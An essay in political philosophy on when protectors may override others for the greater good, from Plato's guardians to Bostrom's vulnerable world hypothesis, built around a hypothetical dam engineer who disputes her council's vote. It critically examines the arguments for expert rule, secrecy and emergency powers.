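# When protectors override others for the greater good: the arguments and the record

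## How the wish to protect becomes a claim to decide

Parents, doctors, officials, generals and revolutionary parties sometimes see themselves as responsible for other people's safety. When those people object to being protected, the protector has to either give way or override them. Philosophers have argued about whether overriding them is justified since ancient Greece, mostly by asking why everyone should have a say in government if a few people know better how to keep a city safe.

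Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, gave these protectors their lasting name, guardians. In the dialogue, Socrates designs an ideal city and puts specially trained guardians in charge of it. He rules that they must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees in passing that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The translator Paul Shorey notes that a particle in the Greek stresses what follows from the very meaning of the word. In that sense Glaucon has a point, because someone who needs watching is not much of a guardian. But citizens can't learn from the definition whether the man who holds the post fits it.

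Some five centuries later, the Roman satirist Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves. He was attacking husbands who lock up their wives, on the grounds that the guards are no more trustworthy than the wives. The economist Leonid Hurwicz set the two remarks side by side in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He explained that Juvenal's question threatens an endless regress, because the guards need second guards, who need third guards, and the supply of guards is finite. But he thought the situation in practice "not so bad". Some rules need no human guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some judges and officials, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, honestly want the rules to hold and have the standing to discourage corrupt subordinates, though he admitted they may be rare. Elections help even without intervenors.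 So the regress does not show that oversight is hopeless, and a guardian can't cite it as a reason for having none.

The political scientist Robert Dahl found versions of Plato's rule by guardians in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as vanguard. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on who should control nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985) argued that a true guardian would need knowledge and also virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue the public good. He added that voters in a democracy can take back the authority they delegate to officials, while people who accept guardians give up their authority permanently and have no recourse short of revolution.

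### The guardian's argument

A guardian, in the broad sense, is any person or body that takes itself to be responsible for protecting others and fit to do so. To go ahead over people's objections, a guardian needs some reasoning, and most versions of it come down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a grave danger.
2. I see it better than those who object.
3. I am fit to hold the power that would stop it.
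4. Waiting for agreement would take too long.
5. Whoever is in that position may override those who object.

So I may override them.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer runs a dam above a valley and holds the keys to its gates. Forty farms lie just below the dam, and a town of three thousand people lies further down. Seepage through the wall has increased for a week, heavy rain is due tomorrow night, and the engineer is sure the dam will fail. Opening the gates would lower the reservoir in time but flood the farms. If the dam fails, the water will destroy both the farms and the town. The town council, which owns the dam, has looked at the same readings, consulted a second engineer and voted to keep the gates shut.

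Her reasoning follows the list in order. She believes the wall is about to fail. She has watched this dam for eleven years, while the councillors have watched it for an afternoon. She wants only to save lives. The council won't meet again until Thursday, after the rain. So she feels sure that anyone who knew what she knows, and could turn the wheel, would have the right to turn it.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the danger, the engineer and the time pressure. Only premise 5 is about what anyone may do, and it is the one people most easily leave unsaid, because it seems too obvious to mention once the other four are in place. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring a right to rule from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

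The premises also have to all be true at once. If the engineer is 90% sure of each of the first four and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, well below her confidence in each one. This figure is only a rough guide because real premises of this kind are not independent. Someone who exaggerates the danger, for example, will probably exaggerate the hurry too. A two-in-three chance of saving a town might still be enough to justify acting.

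Most disputes about protectors concern one or two of these premises. Defenders of expert rule rely on premise 2, the claim to see better. Their critics ask how anyone can tell who does. Estlund opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to greater weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is." Dahl doubted that expertise even covers the whole decision. He imagined two nuclear strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills virtually every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of them. Dahl thought no expert has *the* answer to that choice. The dam poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Engineers can work out how fast water is seeping, but their expertise doesn't settle how many farms to flood for a given gain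 in the town's safety.

Psychologists and historians can contribute most on premise 3, the protector's fitness to hold the power. They can study whether people judge their own reliability well, whether conviction and power make their judgment worse, and whether protectors hand the power back when the danger has passed. People who want to limit protectors' powers and make them answer to others are in effect trying to make premise 3 matter less. The argument from catastrophe and necessity rests on premises 1 and 4. Premise 4 also has a competitive version: if I wait, someone worse will take the power first. Philosophers who object that being right gives nobody a right to rule are disputing premise 5, and can accept all the others. Some people accept that the danger is real but conclude only that the protector may refuse to help or may try to persuade, and may do nothing more.

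### When objections start to count as proof

The engineer might be wrong about the wall. We usually rely on other people's objections to catch such mistakes, but premise 2 can lead the engineer to dismiss those objections. If I assume that I see the danger better than those who object, I will take each objection as a sign that one more person fails to see it.

Suppose the second engineer sends her a memo arguing that the seepage is seasonal. She could put this down to ignorance, since he has been here three days, or to bad faith, since the council pays his fee and two councillors own farms on the flats. She could also count his view as part of the danger, because complacency like his leads to dam failures. Any of these explanations may be true, but it matters whether she turns to them before or after checking his claim. Going through ten years of records and finding no seasonal pattern would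 answer him. But if she had decided he was wrong before she opened the memo, nothing he wrote could have changed her mind. In this self-shielding step, the guardian explains objections away in advance, so dissent makes her more confident.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes the same mechanism in groups in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018). Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out some relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and hearing those voices can be enough to burst it. In an echo chamber, members do hear outsiders, but the group's beliefs include reasons to distrust them, so contrary evidence may strengthen the belief it ought to weaken. Nguyen builds on a study of American conservative talk radio, where the host Rush Limbaugh gave followers both replies to opposing views and reasons to distrust anyone who held them. That evidence is about audiences,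 so it applies to one engineer with a set of keys only by analogy. But the mechanism requires only a belief that discredits its critics in advance, and premise 2 is such a belief if she holds it firmly enough.

Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the dam will fail, and expects a competent reviewer to object 30% of the time if she is right and 90% of the time if she is wrong. The probability that she is right and gets an objection is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that she is wrong and gets one is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The memo should therefore lower her confidence to 0.24 / 0.42, or about 57%. Now suppose she has come to believe that complacent and compromised people fight hardest when the danger is real, so she expects an objection 90% of the time if she is right and 60% of the time if she is wrong. The probabilities become 0.72 and 0.12, and the same memo raises her confidence to about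 86%.

On those second figures, however, if the reviewer had endorsed her forecast, the weights would have been 0.08 and 0.08, and her confidence should have dropped from 80% to 50%. It is hard to imagine anyone in her position doing that. A guardian who becomes more confident whether people object or agree is no longer using their opinions as evidence.

Agreement can mislead her in another way. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted peers *because* they believe in it too. Their agreement should then count for very little, even if each of them reached the view independently. An engineer who confides only in colleagues who already find the readings alarming is in much the same position. What happens to premise 2 can also happen to premise 3. If a trustworthy guardian needs no guard, a request to inspect her work looks like an insult, or a delaying tactic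 by people who want the gates to stay shut.

### Overriding, authority and legitimacy

*Overriding* means imposing a decision on people who object, or going around those with a right to check it. If the engineer opened the gates, she would impose her decision on the farmers and go around the council. *Oversight* is the power of others to inspect, correct, stop or remove a decision-maker. The council has plenty of formal oversight, but less in practice on the night of the storm, when the engineer has the keys.

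*Authority* is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply. Experts have a different kind of authority, and the shared word makes the two easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates them with everyday examples. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to *believe* something. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, set by a body with the right to set it, gives drivers a reason to *act*, whether or not 55 was the best limit. The engineer is an authority on the dam, but that doesn't by itself give her the right to decide for the people in the valley.

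Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of exercising coercive power over others, whether or not the decision is correct. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) ask the underlying question of why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Estlund uses taxes to distinguish legitimacy from authority. If the state's demand for tax creates no duty to pay, the state lacks authority in that case. If it is wrong for the state to jail a person for not paying, the state acts illegitimately by doing so. He traces legitimacy to the process behind a decision, using the jury as his model. A jailer who privately thinks the jury got it wrong must still, within limits, keep the convict locked up, and a vigilante must leave an acquitted man alone.

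Sociologists often use "legitimacy" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people believe in its right to rule. A well-loved guardian can have a great deal of this legitimacy and still lack moral permission. In the moral sense, the council's vote could be legitimate even if it was mistaken, and the engineer could be right about the wall without having any right to touch the gates.

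### For their own good, or for someone else's

*Paternalism* is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* lists three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is motivated only by their welfare or interests. The word "only" matters because guardians usually have several people in mind at once.

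Suppose the farmers have heard the warning and would rather take their chances than lose the harvest. The engineer acts paternalistically if she floods their fields to drive them off the flats and save their lives, but not if she does it to save the town, because then she is harming some people to protect others. If the townspeople had knowingly accepted the risk and she flooded the farms to protect the town anyway, she would be interfering with the farmers for the sake of people who had turned the protection down. The encyclopedia calls this impure paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restrains manufacturers to protect willing smokers.

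Which objections apply depends on whether people are overridden for their own good or for the good of others. Mill held that the only purpose that justifies power over people against their will is preventing harm to others. He wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" (reprinted in *Paternalism*, a 2012 Pomona College course handout). This principle rules out flooding the farmers for their own sake, but it does not rule out flooding them to protect the town. So a reader can reject all paternalism without rejecting the guardian's argument, which in its most serious forms is about third parties.

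Mill allowed some interference even in the farmers' case. He imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, with no time to warn him. A *soft paternalist* would hold the man back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a *hard paternalist* would sometimes hold him back even if he did. In the valley, a soft paternalist would want the engineer to go door to door to make sure everyone had understood the danger.

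### What the engineer could do

She could **warn** people by taking the readings back to the council, publishing them, calling every farm and asking the town to move to high ground. As long as she is honest, the decision stays with the council however hard she presses, and people can still ignore her. If she doctors the readings to frighten the councillors into opening the gates, she bypasses their judgment just as much as if she had used the keys.

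She could **resign** and stop lending her skill and her name to a plan she thinks will kill people. The council would keep its power over the gates and could appoint someone else, though perhaps not by tomorrow night.

She could **refuse an order**. If the council tells her to sign a certificate that the dam is sound, she can decline, and the council can dismiss her and find someone else to sign. Her refusal withholds only her own help, whereas locking the control room as well would go beyond refusal.

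Or she could **open the gates**. The farmers would then lose their fields because of her decision, she would have overridden the council's vote, and neither the farmers nor the council could undo it in the morning. This is the only one of the four acts that needs the guardian's argument, provided she has been honest in the others.

The law sometimes allows an act like that. Hawaii's criminal code has a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* (1972), the actor must believe the conduct is necessary to avoid an imminent harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. The defence fails if the legislature has plainly ruled it out, if the law already has a specific defence for the situation, or if the actor's only reason was that the statute seemed unwise. An encyclopedia entry on the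 necessity defence, *Justification*, adds that the act must be the least harmful alternative, and that someone who knew of a milder one cannot use the defence. Under the official commentary on the Hawaii statute, a high probability of disaster is enough, since nobody can be certain of one beforehand.

So the law partly supports premise 5, but a court and jury, not the engineer, judge her case afterwards. That would be hard if she opened the gates and the wall held, because lowering the water might have saved it, or it might never have been going to fail. The jury would have to go by the readings she had that night and whether she had tried the siren first.

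## The case for rule by those who know best

Plato used a story about a ship to argue that those who know best should rule. In Book 6 of *The Republic*, Socrates imagines a captain who is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and not very good at navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain, take over the ship and help themselves to the stores. They call anyone who helps them an able seaman, and dismiss a man who studies the seasons, the stars and the winds as a useless star-gazer. Readers usually take the captain to represent the citizens, the sailors politicians, and the star-gazer the philosopher.

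Socrates blames the people who won't use the navigator. He says people who need governing should go to someone who can govern, as a sick man goes to a doctor, and a good ruler shouldn't have to beg. The true pilot will steer "whether other people like or not". This is a very early form of premise 5 of the guardian's argument. The story makes the premise attractive because the crew can't recognise the skill they lack, so a vote among them is a poor way to find a navigator.

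### Tests, poverty and a lie

Plato did not think a talent for philosophy made a ruler safe. Adeimantus, another of Socrates' companions, objects that most people who keep studying philosophy into adulthood turn into "strange monsters", and that even the best become useless. Socrates agrees, and adds that the most gifted minds become the worst when badly educated.

So the selection of guardians has to be severe. In Book 3 of *The Republic*, Socrates lists the ways people lose their conviction that they should serve the city. They can be argued out of it or forget it over time, give it up under pain or grief, or be swayed by pleasure or fear. The city should test candidates against all of these from childhood and reject those who fail. Socrates wants someone watching the future guardians "at every age", even though Glaucon may have found it absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

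He then takes away their property. The guardians' soldiers are stronger than the citizens they protect and might turn on them, as a shepherd's dogs might turn on the sheep. They will therefore live in shared quarters, eat together, draw a fixed wage that covers only the year's expenses, and never be under the same roof as gold. When Glaucon says that their education is already good enough, Socrates replies that he "cannot be so confident", which is a serious concession to the critics of guardians. But the ban on property deals only with greed, and a guardian without property can still love power or be honestly mistaken. The people who watch and test the guardians also belong to the ruling group, so the citizens have no way to act if the whole group goes wrong.

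Socrates also proposes telling the citizens a lie, which the rulers themselves should believe if possible. They would be told that they grew inside the earth and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and brass and iron into the farmers and craftsmen. A child whose metal differs from its parents' should move to the class that matches it, because an oracle in the tale says the city will perish when a man of brass or iron guards it. Socrates is embarrassed to tell this story, but thinks that believing it would make people care more for the city and each other. It would also make it very hard to ask whether a particular ruler is any good, and rulers who believed it would have one less reason to doubt their own fitness.

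### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked much less of rulers than Plato did. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that authorities exist to serve the people under them, a view known as the service conception. Its central claim is the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. The thesis holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person will probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

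"Binding" here means that a directive replaces some of a person's other reasons, whereas advice only adds to them. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is an example. Every driver has a reason to avoid a collision, but no driver can work out alone which side the others will choose. If a legislator picks the left, drivers who obey will crash less often than drivers who decide for themselves. A driver who weighs the rule against the smoother surface on the right misunderstands its purpose, which is to replace such considerations.

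Raz also limited the thesis to matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, which would probably exclude the choice of a spouse. And he required that people be able to know that the authority knows better. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, says this means they must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.

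The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's thesis is still too permissive about who has authority. Suppose I have good reason to save for retirement and would do best by following a financial expert's instructions. On Darwall's reading, that meets Raz's condition, yet the expert has no right to my obedience. If I spend the money on a boat, I may be a fool, but I don't owe her an explanation. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, calls the benefits of obeying "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A bribe to believe that it will rain is similarly the wrong kind of reason, since it makes the belief profitable without being evidence of rain. On Darwall's view, one person can give another binding orders only if the two are accountable to each other, as citizens and an elected government can be.

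Raz agreed that the expert has no authority, but denied that the thesis gives her any. Once she has named the right pension fund and I believe her, I know as much about that choice as she does, so I gain nothing by treating her word as an order. Expertise supports authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination.

This reply weakens the case for a guardian who relies on knowledge alone, such as the engineer who wants to open the dam against the council's vote. If the council has no way to tell that she knows better, Raz's own condition denies her authority. If it can tell, and believes her, it can order the gates open itself. That leaves a council that could recognise her better judgment but refuses to, out of laziness or pride. Guardians tend to describe their opponents this way, but this council has a second engineer who has looked at the seepage and disagrees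 with her. Raz's thesis is also about directives, so it might allow her to order an evacuation, but opening the gates doesn't involve asking anyone to obey her.

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, defends part of the case for experts. Against Darwall, she argues that we hold ourselves accountable for our beliefs as well as our actions. I can deserve blame for ignoring readily available evidence. So a true claim about what I should do can bind me, and an expert may be the person who makes it. Peter uses an example from the philosopher David Enoch to explain how advice still differs from an order. Drivers always have a reason to stop if a pedestrian starts to cross, but it becomes active only when someone steps onto the road. A rule about which side to drive on activates a reason in the same way, because drivers already needed to coordinate. The pension expert's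 advice instead points out what I already had active reason to do.

But Peter thinks expertise soon reaches its limits in politics. On abortion, climate change or social services, both the facts and the values are hard to establish, and when others have valid grounds to contest the experts' claims, those claims can't support authority. Authority then has to come from procedures that people agree to be bound by, as two people in a quarrel may accept an arbitrator without agreeing on who is right. Peter adds that a government damages its own legitimacy if it ignores expertise it could have used. The engineer would therefore have a real complaint if the council had never looked at her readings, but she would still have no right to the keys while a competent colleague had good grounds to dispute those readings.

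### A right to competent decisions

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan starts with a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence, or because it dislikes his race, or because someone has bribed it. The man can object that nobody may lock him up on such a verdict, even if most other juries do their work well. Brennan applies the same standard to government. His competence principle holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to seriously harm their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith by any body. Brennan thinks that many voters behave like the bad jury, and elections have consequences at least as grave as those of trials.

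Brennan therefore favours epistocracy, a system in which those who know more rule or have extra political power, if it would work better in practice than democracy. For instance, voters might have to pass an exam, or a council of well-informed citizens might be able to veto laws but not make them. Brennan accepts Estlund's point that knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to rule, and claims only that incompetence can disqualify someone from ruling.

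Brennan's argument is more careful than Plato's because it rests on a complaint that belongs to the people who bear the risk. It also gives a guardian less support, since disqualifying bad decision-makers doesn't establish who should replace them. Mistaken decisions aren't always incompetent, either. The council looked at the readings and took a second opinion, so its decision may have been competent even if the dam fails. The principle also applies to the engineer, because if she floods forty farms after refusing to read her colleague's memo, the farmers can make the same complaint against her.

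### May those who know better hide their reasons?

Plato's lie raises a question that Raz's and Brennan's arguments leave open, which is whether those who know better should keep the truth from ordinary people who would misuse it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded with some reluctance that perhaps they should. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce overall. Suppose that breaking a rule would do good in one unusual case, but that news of it would encourage thousands of people to break the rule when they shouldn't. Then the act might be right only if nobody found out. Sidgwick saw that the same reasoning applies to the doctrine itself. If believing that secrecy can make an act right would make people behave worse, the "enlightened few" should keep that belief to themselves too. Philosophers call this *esoteric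 morality*.

Bernard Williams used the name "Government House utilitarianism" for the view that an elite should govern by utilitarian reasoning it keeps from everyone else. The name comes from the residences of British colonial governors, who alone knew the real justification for the rules their subjects lived by. Williams's objection applies even to kind and unselfish governors, because they would still be managing people who could not examine or reject the reasons for what was happening to them.

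In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick, arguing that if consequences decide what is right, and publicity changes the consequences, then it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Finding this repellent does not refute it. Our disapproval of secret rule-breaking is useful because it discourages the many people who would get it wrong, so a utilitarian can want us to keep it. The position is consistent, and hard to reject for someone who accepts that only consequences count. Kant and John Rawls rejected it by requiring that moral principles be ones people can acknowledge publicly.

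Even on Sidgwick's terms, the permission is narrower than it looks. Suppose the engineer could save five lives this week by falsifying her readings, but if she were exposed, people would ignore later warnings and a hundred would die. The forgery does more good than harm only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. She would have to estimate that chance alone, because consulting others could expose her. Secrecy also prevents objections that might have shown her she was wrong about the dam. A careful utilitarian would count that harm too, but the person keeping the secret is badly placed to measure it.

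### Dahl against the guardians

Robert Dahl treated the case for guardianship fairly, and in *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) he spent a chapter on guardianship before turning to its faults. In *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998), his imaginary guardians say that they too believe in human equality and will weigh everyone's interests equally, but that they know better how to serve those interests. It is therefore no use accusing them of contempt for ordinary people, since they may feel none.

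Dahl's lecture on nuclear weapons, drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), takes up what looks like the best case for experts, since few decisions are as technical or as dangerous. He points out that the people who plan for nuclear war must also answer moral questions. They must decide whether it's permissible to threaten an atrocity in order to prevent one, which targets are legitimate if most have civilians nearby, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. A strategist's training provides no special competence in these questions, and Dahl suspects that it may even dull the moral sense. He thinks no existing discipline combines moral and technical understanding. As a test for any that claims to, he proposes that its members say what they would do in a dozen areas of policy and let specialists in each area examine the answers.

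Technical knowledge doesn't settle attitudes to risk either. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu epidemic will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and will otherwise save nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends entirely on one's attitude to risk. Most people pick the certain option. When the researchers reworded the options without changing the outcomes, most people picked the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. This counts against anyone who claims power on the ground that experts choose more rationally, though it doesn't show that voters are wise.

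Plato compares the state to a ship, where everyone aboard presumably wants to reach the same harbour, but citizens often disagree about what their government should aim for. Dahl gives the example of choosing between preserving a wilderness and keeping jobs for miners and loggers. Rulers also differ from doctors, because a patient may take a doctor's advice without giving the doctor the power to impose the treatment, while a government can use force on people who would have chosen different rulers.

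Finally, Dahl expects that even good guardians, or their successors, will start abusing power within a few years or a few generations. The authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century claimed to be guardians of the common good. Dahl argues that such regimes are also very prone to blunders, because subordinates feed the rulers distorted information and nobody checks the rulers' eccentricities. None of these regimes found a satisfactory way to choose and train good guardians, or to remove bad ones from the top. Guardians who choose their own successors may become a hereditary club, but if someone else chooses, that person or group replaces the guardians as the final judge.

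### What a defender can answer

Shaveko (2024), in *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* ("Democracy and Substantive Justice"), answers Dahl on each point. Shaveko reads Dahl as denying that there are moral truths, and replies that even if there were none, it wouldn't follow that everyone should vote. That reading seems too strong for *On Democracy*, where Dahl says only that ethical judgments are not scientific in the usual sense. Shaveko argues more persuasively that if some moral views are better than others, people who spend years studying them will probably reason about them more carefully than people who don't. Shaveko suggests that philosophers might help citizens find contradictions in their own views, as when people distrust welfare in general but support almost every particular welfare programme, but does not infer that philosophers may impose their conclusions.

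Shaveko accepts that unchecked rulers are likely to become corrupt, but asks why the people as a whole must be the ones to check them. Parts of an elite could check one another, he argues, and the public has interests of its own. In an example he takes from the legal philosopher Carlos Nino, the residents of an apartment building vote to make the one man on the ground floor pay for repairing the lift. The vote satisfies nearly everyone, but that does not make it fairer.

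Experts are usually identified by other experts. Physicists judge physicists, and doctors are not licensed by popular vote. Shaveko also cites the suggestion that even if we can't pick out the wisest 0.1% of people, we could exclude the most ignorant 10 or 20%. The comparison with doctors helps the case for guardians less than it first appears, because a licence normally lets a doctor treat only people who agree to it. Shaveko notes that people who endanger others can be given compulsory psychiatric treatment, but Dahl would require something like a court to find independently that an adult can't look after their own interests.

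These answers somewhat weaken Dahl's case for giving everyone an equal vote. They give less support to a guardian who is accountable to nobody, because Shaveko's experts still have to satisfy other experts and submit to checks. A lone engineer who has overruled her colleague and her council meets neither requirement.

She could reply that Dahl was arguing about something much larger than a dam. He concludes that no group of adults is so much better qualified than the rest that it should have "complete and final authority" over the state. She wants control of one set of gates for one night, and would happily give it back on Thursday. She can accept everything Dahl says against philosopher-kings and still cite the rain due tomorrow as a reason to let her control the gates.

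## The case from catastrophe and necessity

In appealing to tomorrow's rain, the engineer assumes that the ordinary limits on what she may do no longer apply when the harm is large enough and there is no time to ask. Most people accept some version of this, since few would blame a passer-by for breaking a window to reach a child in a burning house. They disagree about how large and how close the harm must be, and about who decides whether it meets that standard.

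### Acting first and answering afterwards

John Locke (1689) gave this idea its classic political form in the *Second Treatise of Government*. Locke argued that a legislature is slow, has many members, isn't always sitting and can't foresee everything. If a house is on fire, for example, someone may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames, even if the law makes no exception for fires. He therefore left the executive a power, which he called *prerogative*, to act at its own discretion for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law.

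Locke argued that the people let a ruler act outside the law only for their benefit, so a ruler who uses this power for anything else has no right to it. He thought people rarely examine such acts while the acts plainly help them. If a later ruler abuses the power, the people may define its limits by statute, and in Locke's view this takes away nothing that ever belonged to the ruler.

Locke also worried about good rulers. People let a trusted ruler's powers grow, and worse successors then cite his actions as a precedent. Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes are the "most dangerous to the liberties of their people". If the engineer seized the gates and saved the town, the next engineer could cite that as a precedent, and might be less careful or less honest.

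Locke asks who can judge whether a ruler has used prerogative well, and answers that there can be "no judge on earth" between an executive and a legislature that meets only when the executive calls it. The people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant taking up arms and leaving the outcome to God. He didn't expect constant revolts, because people put up with a great deal until the majority feels the harm. Their judgment is therefore a late and violent check, and it offers very little to a minority whom the ruler sacrifices for everyone else. Locke gave even a single wronged man the right to appeal to heaven, but forty farming families would have little chance against a town grateful for the ruler's decision.

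Locke's prerogative also fits the engineer badly. It belongs to an executive whom the people have trusted with government, and she is an employee. Locke justified it mainly on the grounds that lawmakers may be absent or may not have foreseen the danger, but the council has looked at this wall and voted on it. She would have a better case if a crack opened an hour after the vote and the phones were down, because the council would not have decided what to do about the crack.

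### Dirty hands and supreme emergency

On Locke's account, a ruler who breaks the law for the public good seems to have done nothing wrong. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought such a ruler might have done something terrible and still been right to do it. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagined a politician who takes office in the middle of a colonial war. His forces capture a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within a day. The politician orders the rebel leader tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

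Walzer thinks the politician has dirty hands. He did what he had to do for the people in the buildings, but he also wronged the prisoner, and if he is a good man he will feel guilty. A utilitarian would say he has nothing to feel guilty about if the torture was for the best, though it may be useful for politicians to feel guilty. Walzer replied that the rule against torture still applies when someone has a good reason to break it. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept execution as the punishment for killing, but he saw that usually nobody punishes politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state.

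This makes dirty hands a poor safeguard against a mistaken guardian. The politician can agonise sincerely and still have the wrong prisoner. Guilt may make him hesitate, but it gives him no new information about the bombs, and he may take his anguish as proof that he is acting responsibly.

Walzer set stricter conditions in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he discussed the deliberate bombing of civilians. He borrowed Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both very close and exceptionally horrifying. Both conditions must hold, so the prospect of losing an ordinary war never qualifies. He thought Britain may have met them when it stood alone against Nazi Germany and could strike back only with its bombers. By the middle of 1942, with the Soviet Union and the United States in the war, a German victory was no longer imminent, so the emergency could no longer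 justify the bombing, even if it once had. The bombing continued for nearly three more years, and most of the German civilians it killed died in that period.

Walzer confined this exception to political communities. He didn't think a private person may kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, however desperate he is. The philosopher Tony Coady objected that this favours states without a good reason. If a community's survival can justify killing innocent people, it is hard to see why a rebel movement or any other group defending its people couldn't use the same excuse. Coady would rather drop the exception than extend it. A group that thinks it is protecting all of humanity could claim the exception even more easily, since it could say that every community is at stake.

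### Rights up to a threshold

The engineer isn't proposing to kill anyone. If the farmers leave in time, she will only ruin their fields and perhaps their homes, so it would be odd to require a danger on the scale of Nazism before she may act. *Threshold deontology* can take account of this. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. An absolutist would refuse to torture one innocent person to prevent a nuclear war. Threshold deontologists such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore think that is plainly the wrong answer, because although violating rights for ordinary gains is wrong, it becomes permissible once the harm to be prevented passes a certain level. Robert Nozick, an unusually strict defender of rights, left open whether people might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

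The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such threshold is arbitrary. If it is a thousand lives, nobody may kill an innocent person to save 999 people, but the killing becomes permissible once one more person is in danger. Moore answers that the threshold can be real without being sharp, just as a heap of stones is real even though nobody can say which stone made it a heap. Defenders can add that the threshold should depend on how serious the wrong is, so flooding a field takes much less to justify than killing a farmer.

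These are reasonable replies to Alexander, but a blurred threshold that moves with the case gives a guardian more room to decide that it has been passed. She also has to judge how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether her act would prevent it when nothing milder would. Under the theory, her act is permissible only if the threshold *has* been passed, and her thinking so is not enough. The councillors may well be threshold deontologists too, and agree that a town of three thousand outweighs forty farms, but believe that the wall will hold. She and the council then share a moral theory and still need someone to decide between them. A court could do it afterwards, as with the necessity defence, or the law could name someone in advance, as many constitutions do for emergencies.

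### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what we might have to give up if a future invention could devastate civilization. He compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks we haven't drawn one yet because we've been lucky, and we can't put a ball back once we've drawn it.

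To show what a black ball might look like, he imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government that banned physics could not have explained the ban, and expelled students would have speculated about the reason until some guessed it. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand.

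The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
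- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives. Most are partly selfish, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Easy bombs would be dangerous because of the third group, but other black balls could cause catastrophe without such people. A weapon might give whichever state strikes first a decisive advantage, or millions of people might each profit from something that causes ruin when everyone does it. A technology could also have a hidden flaw that kills people even though its users mean no harm.

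He then argues that milder remedies generally wouldn't be enough. Secrecy fails when others rediscover the idea, and controls on materials fail when those materials are as common as glass and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

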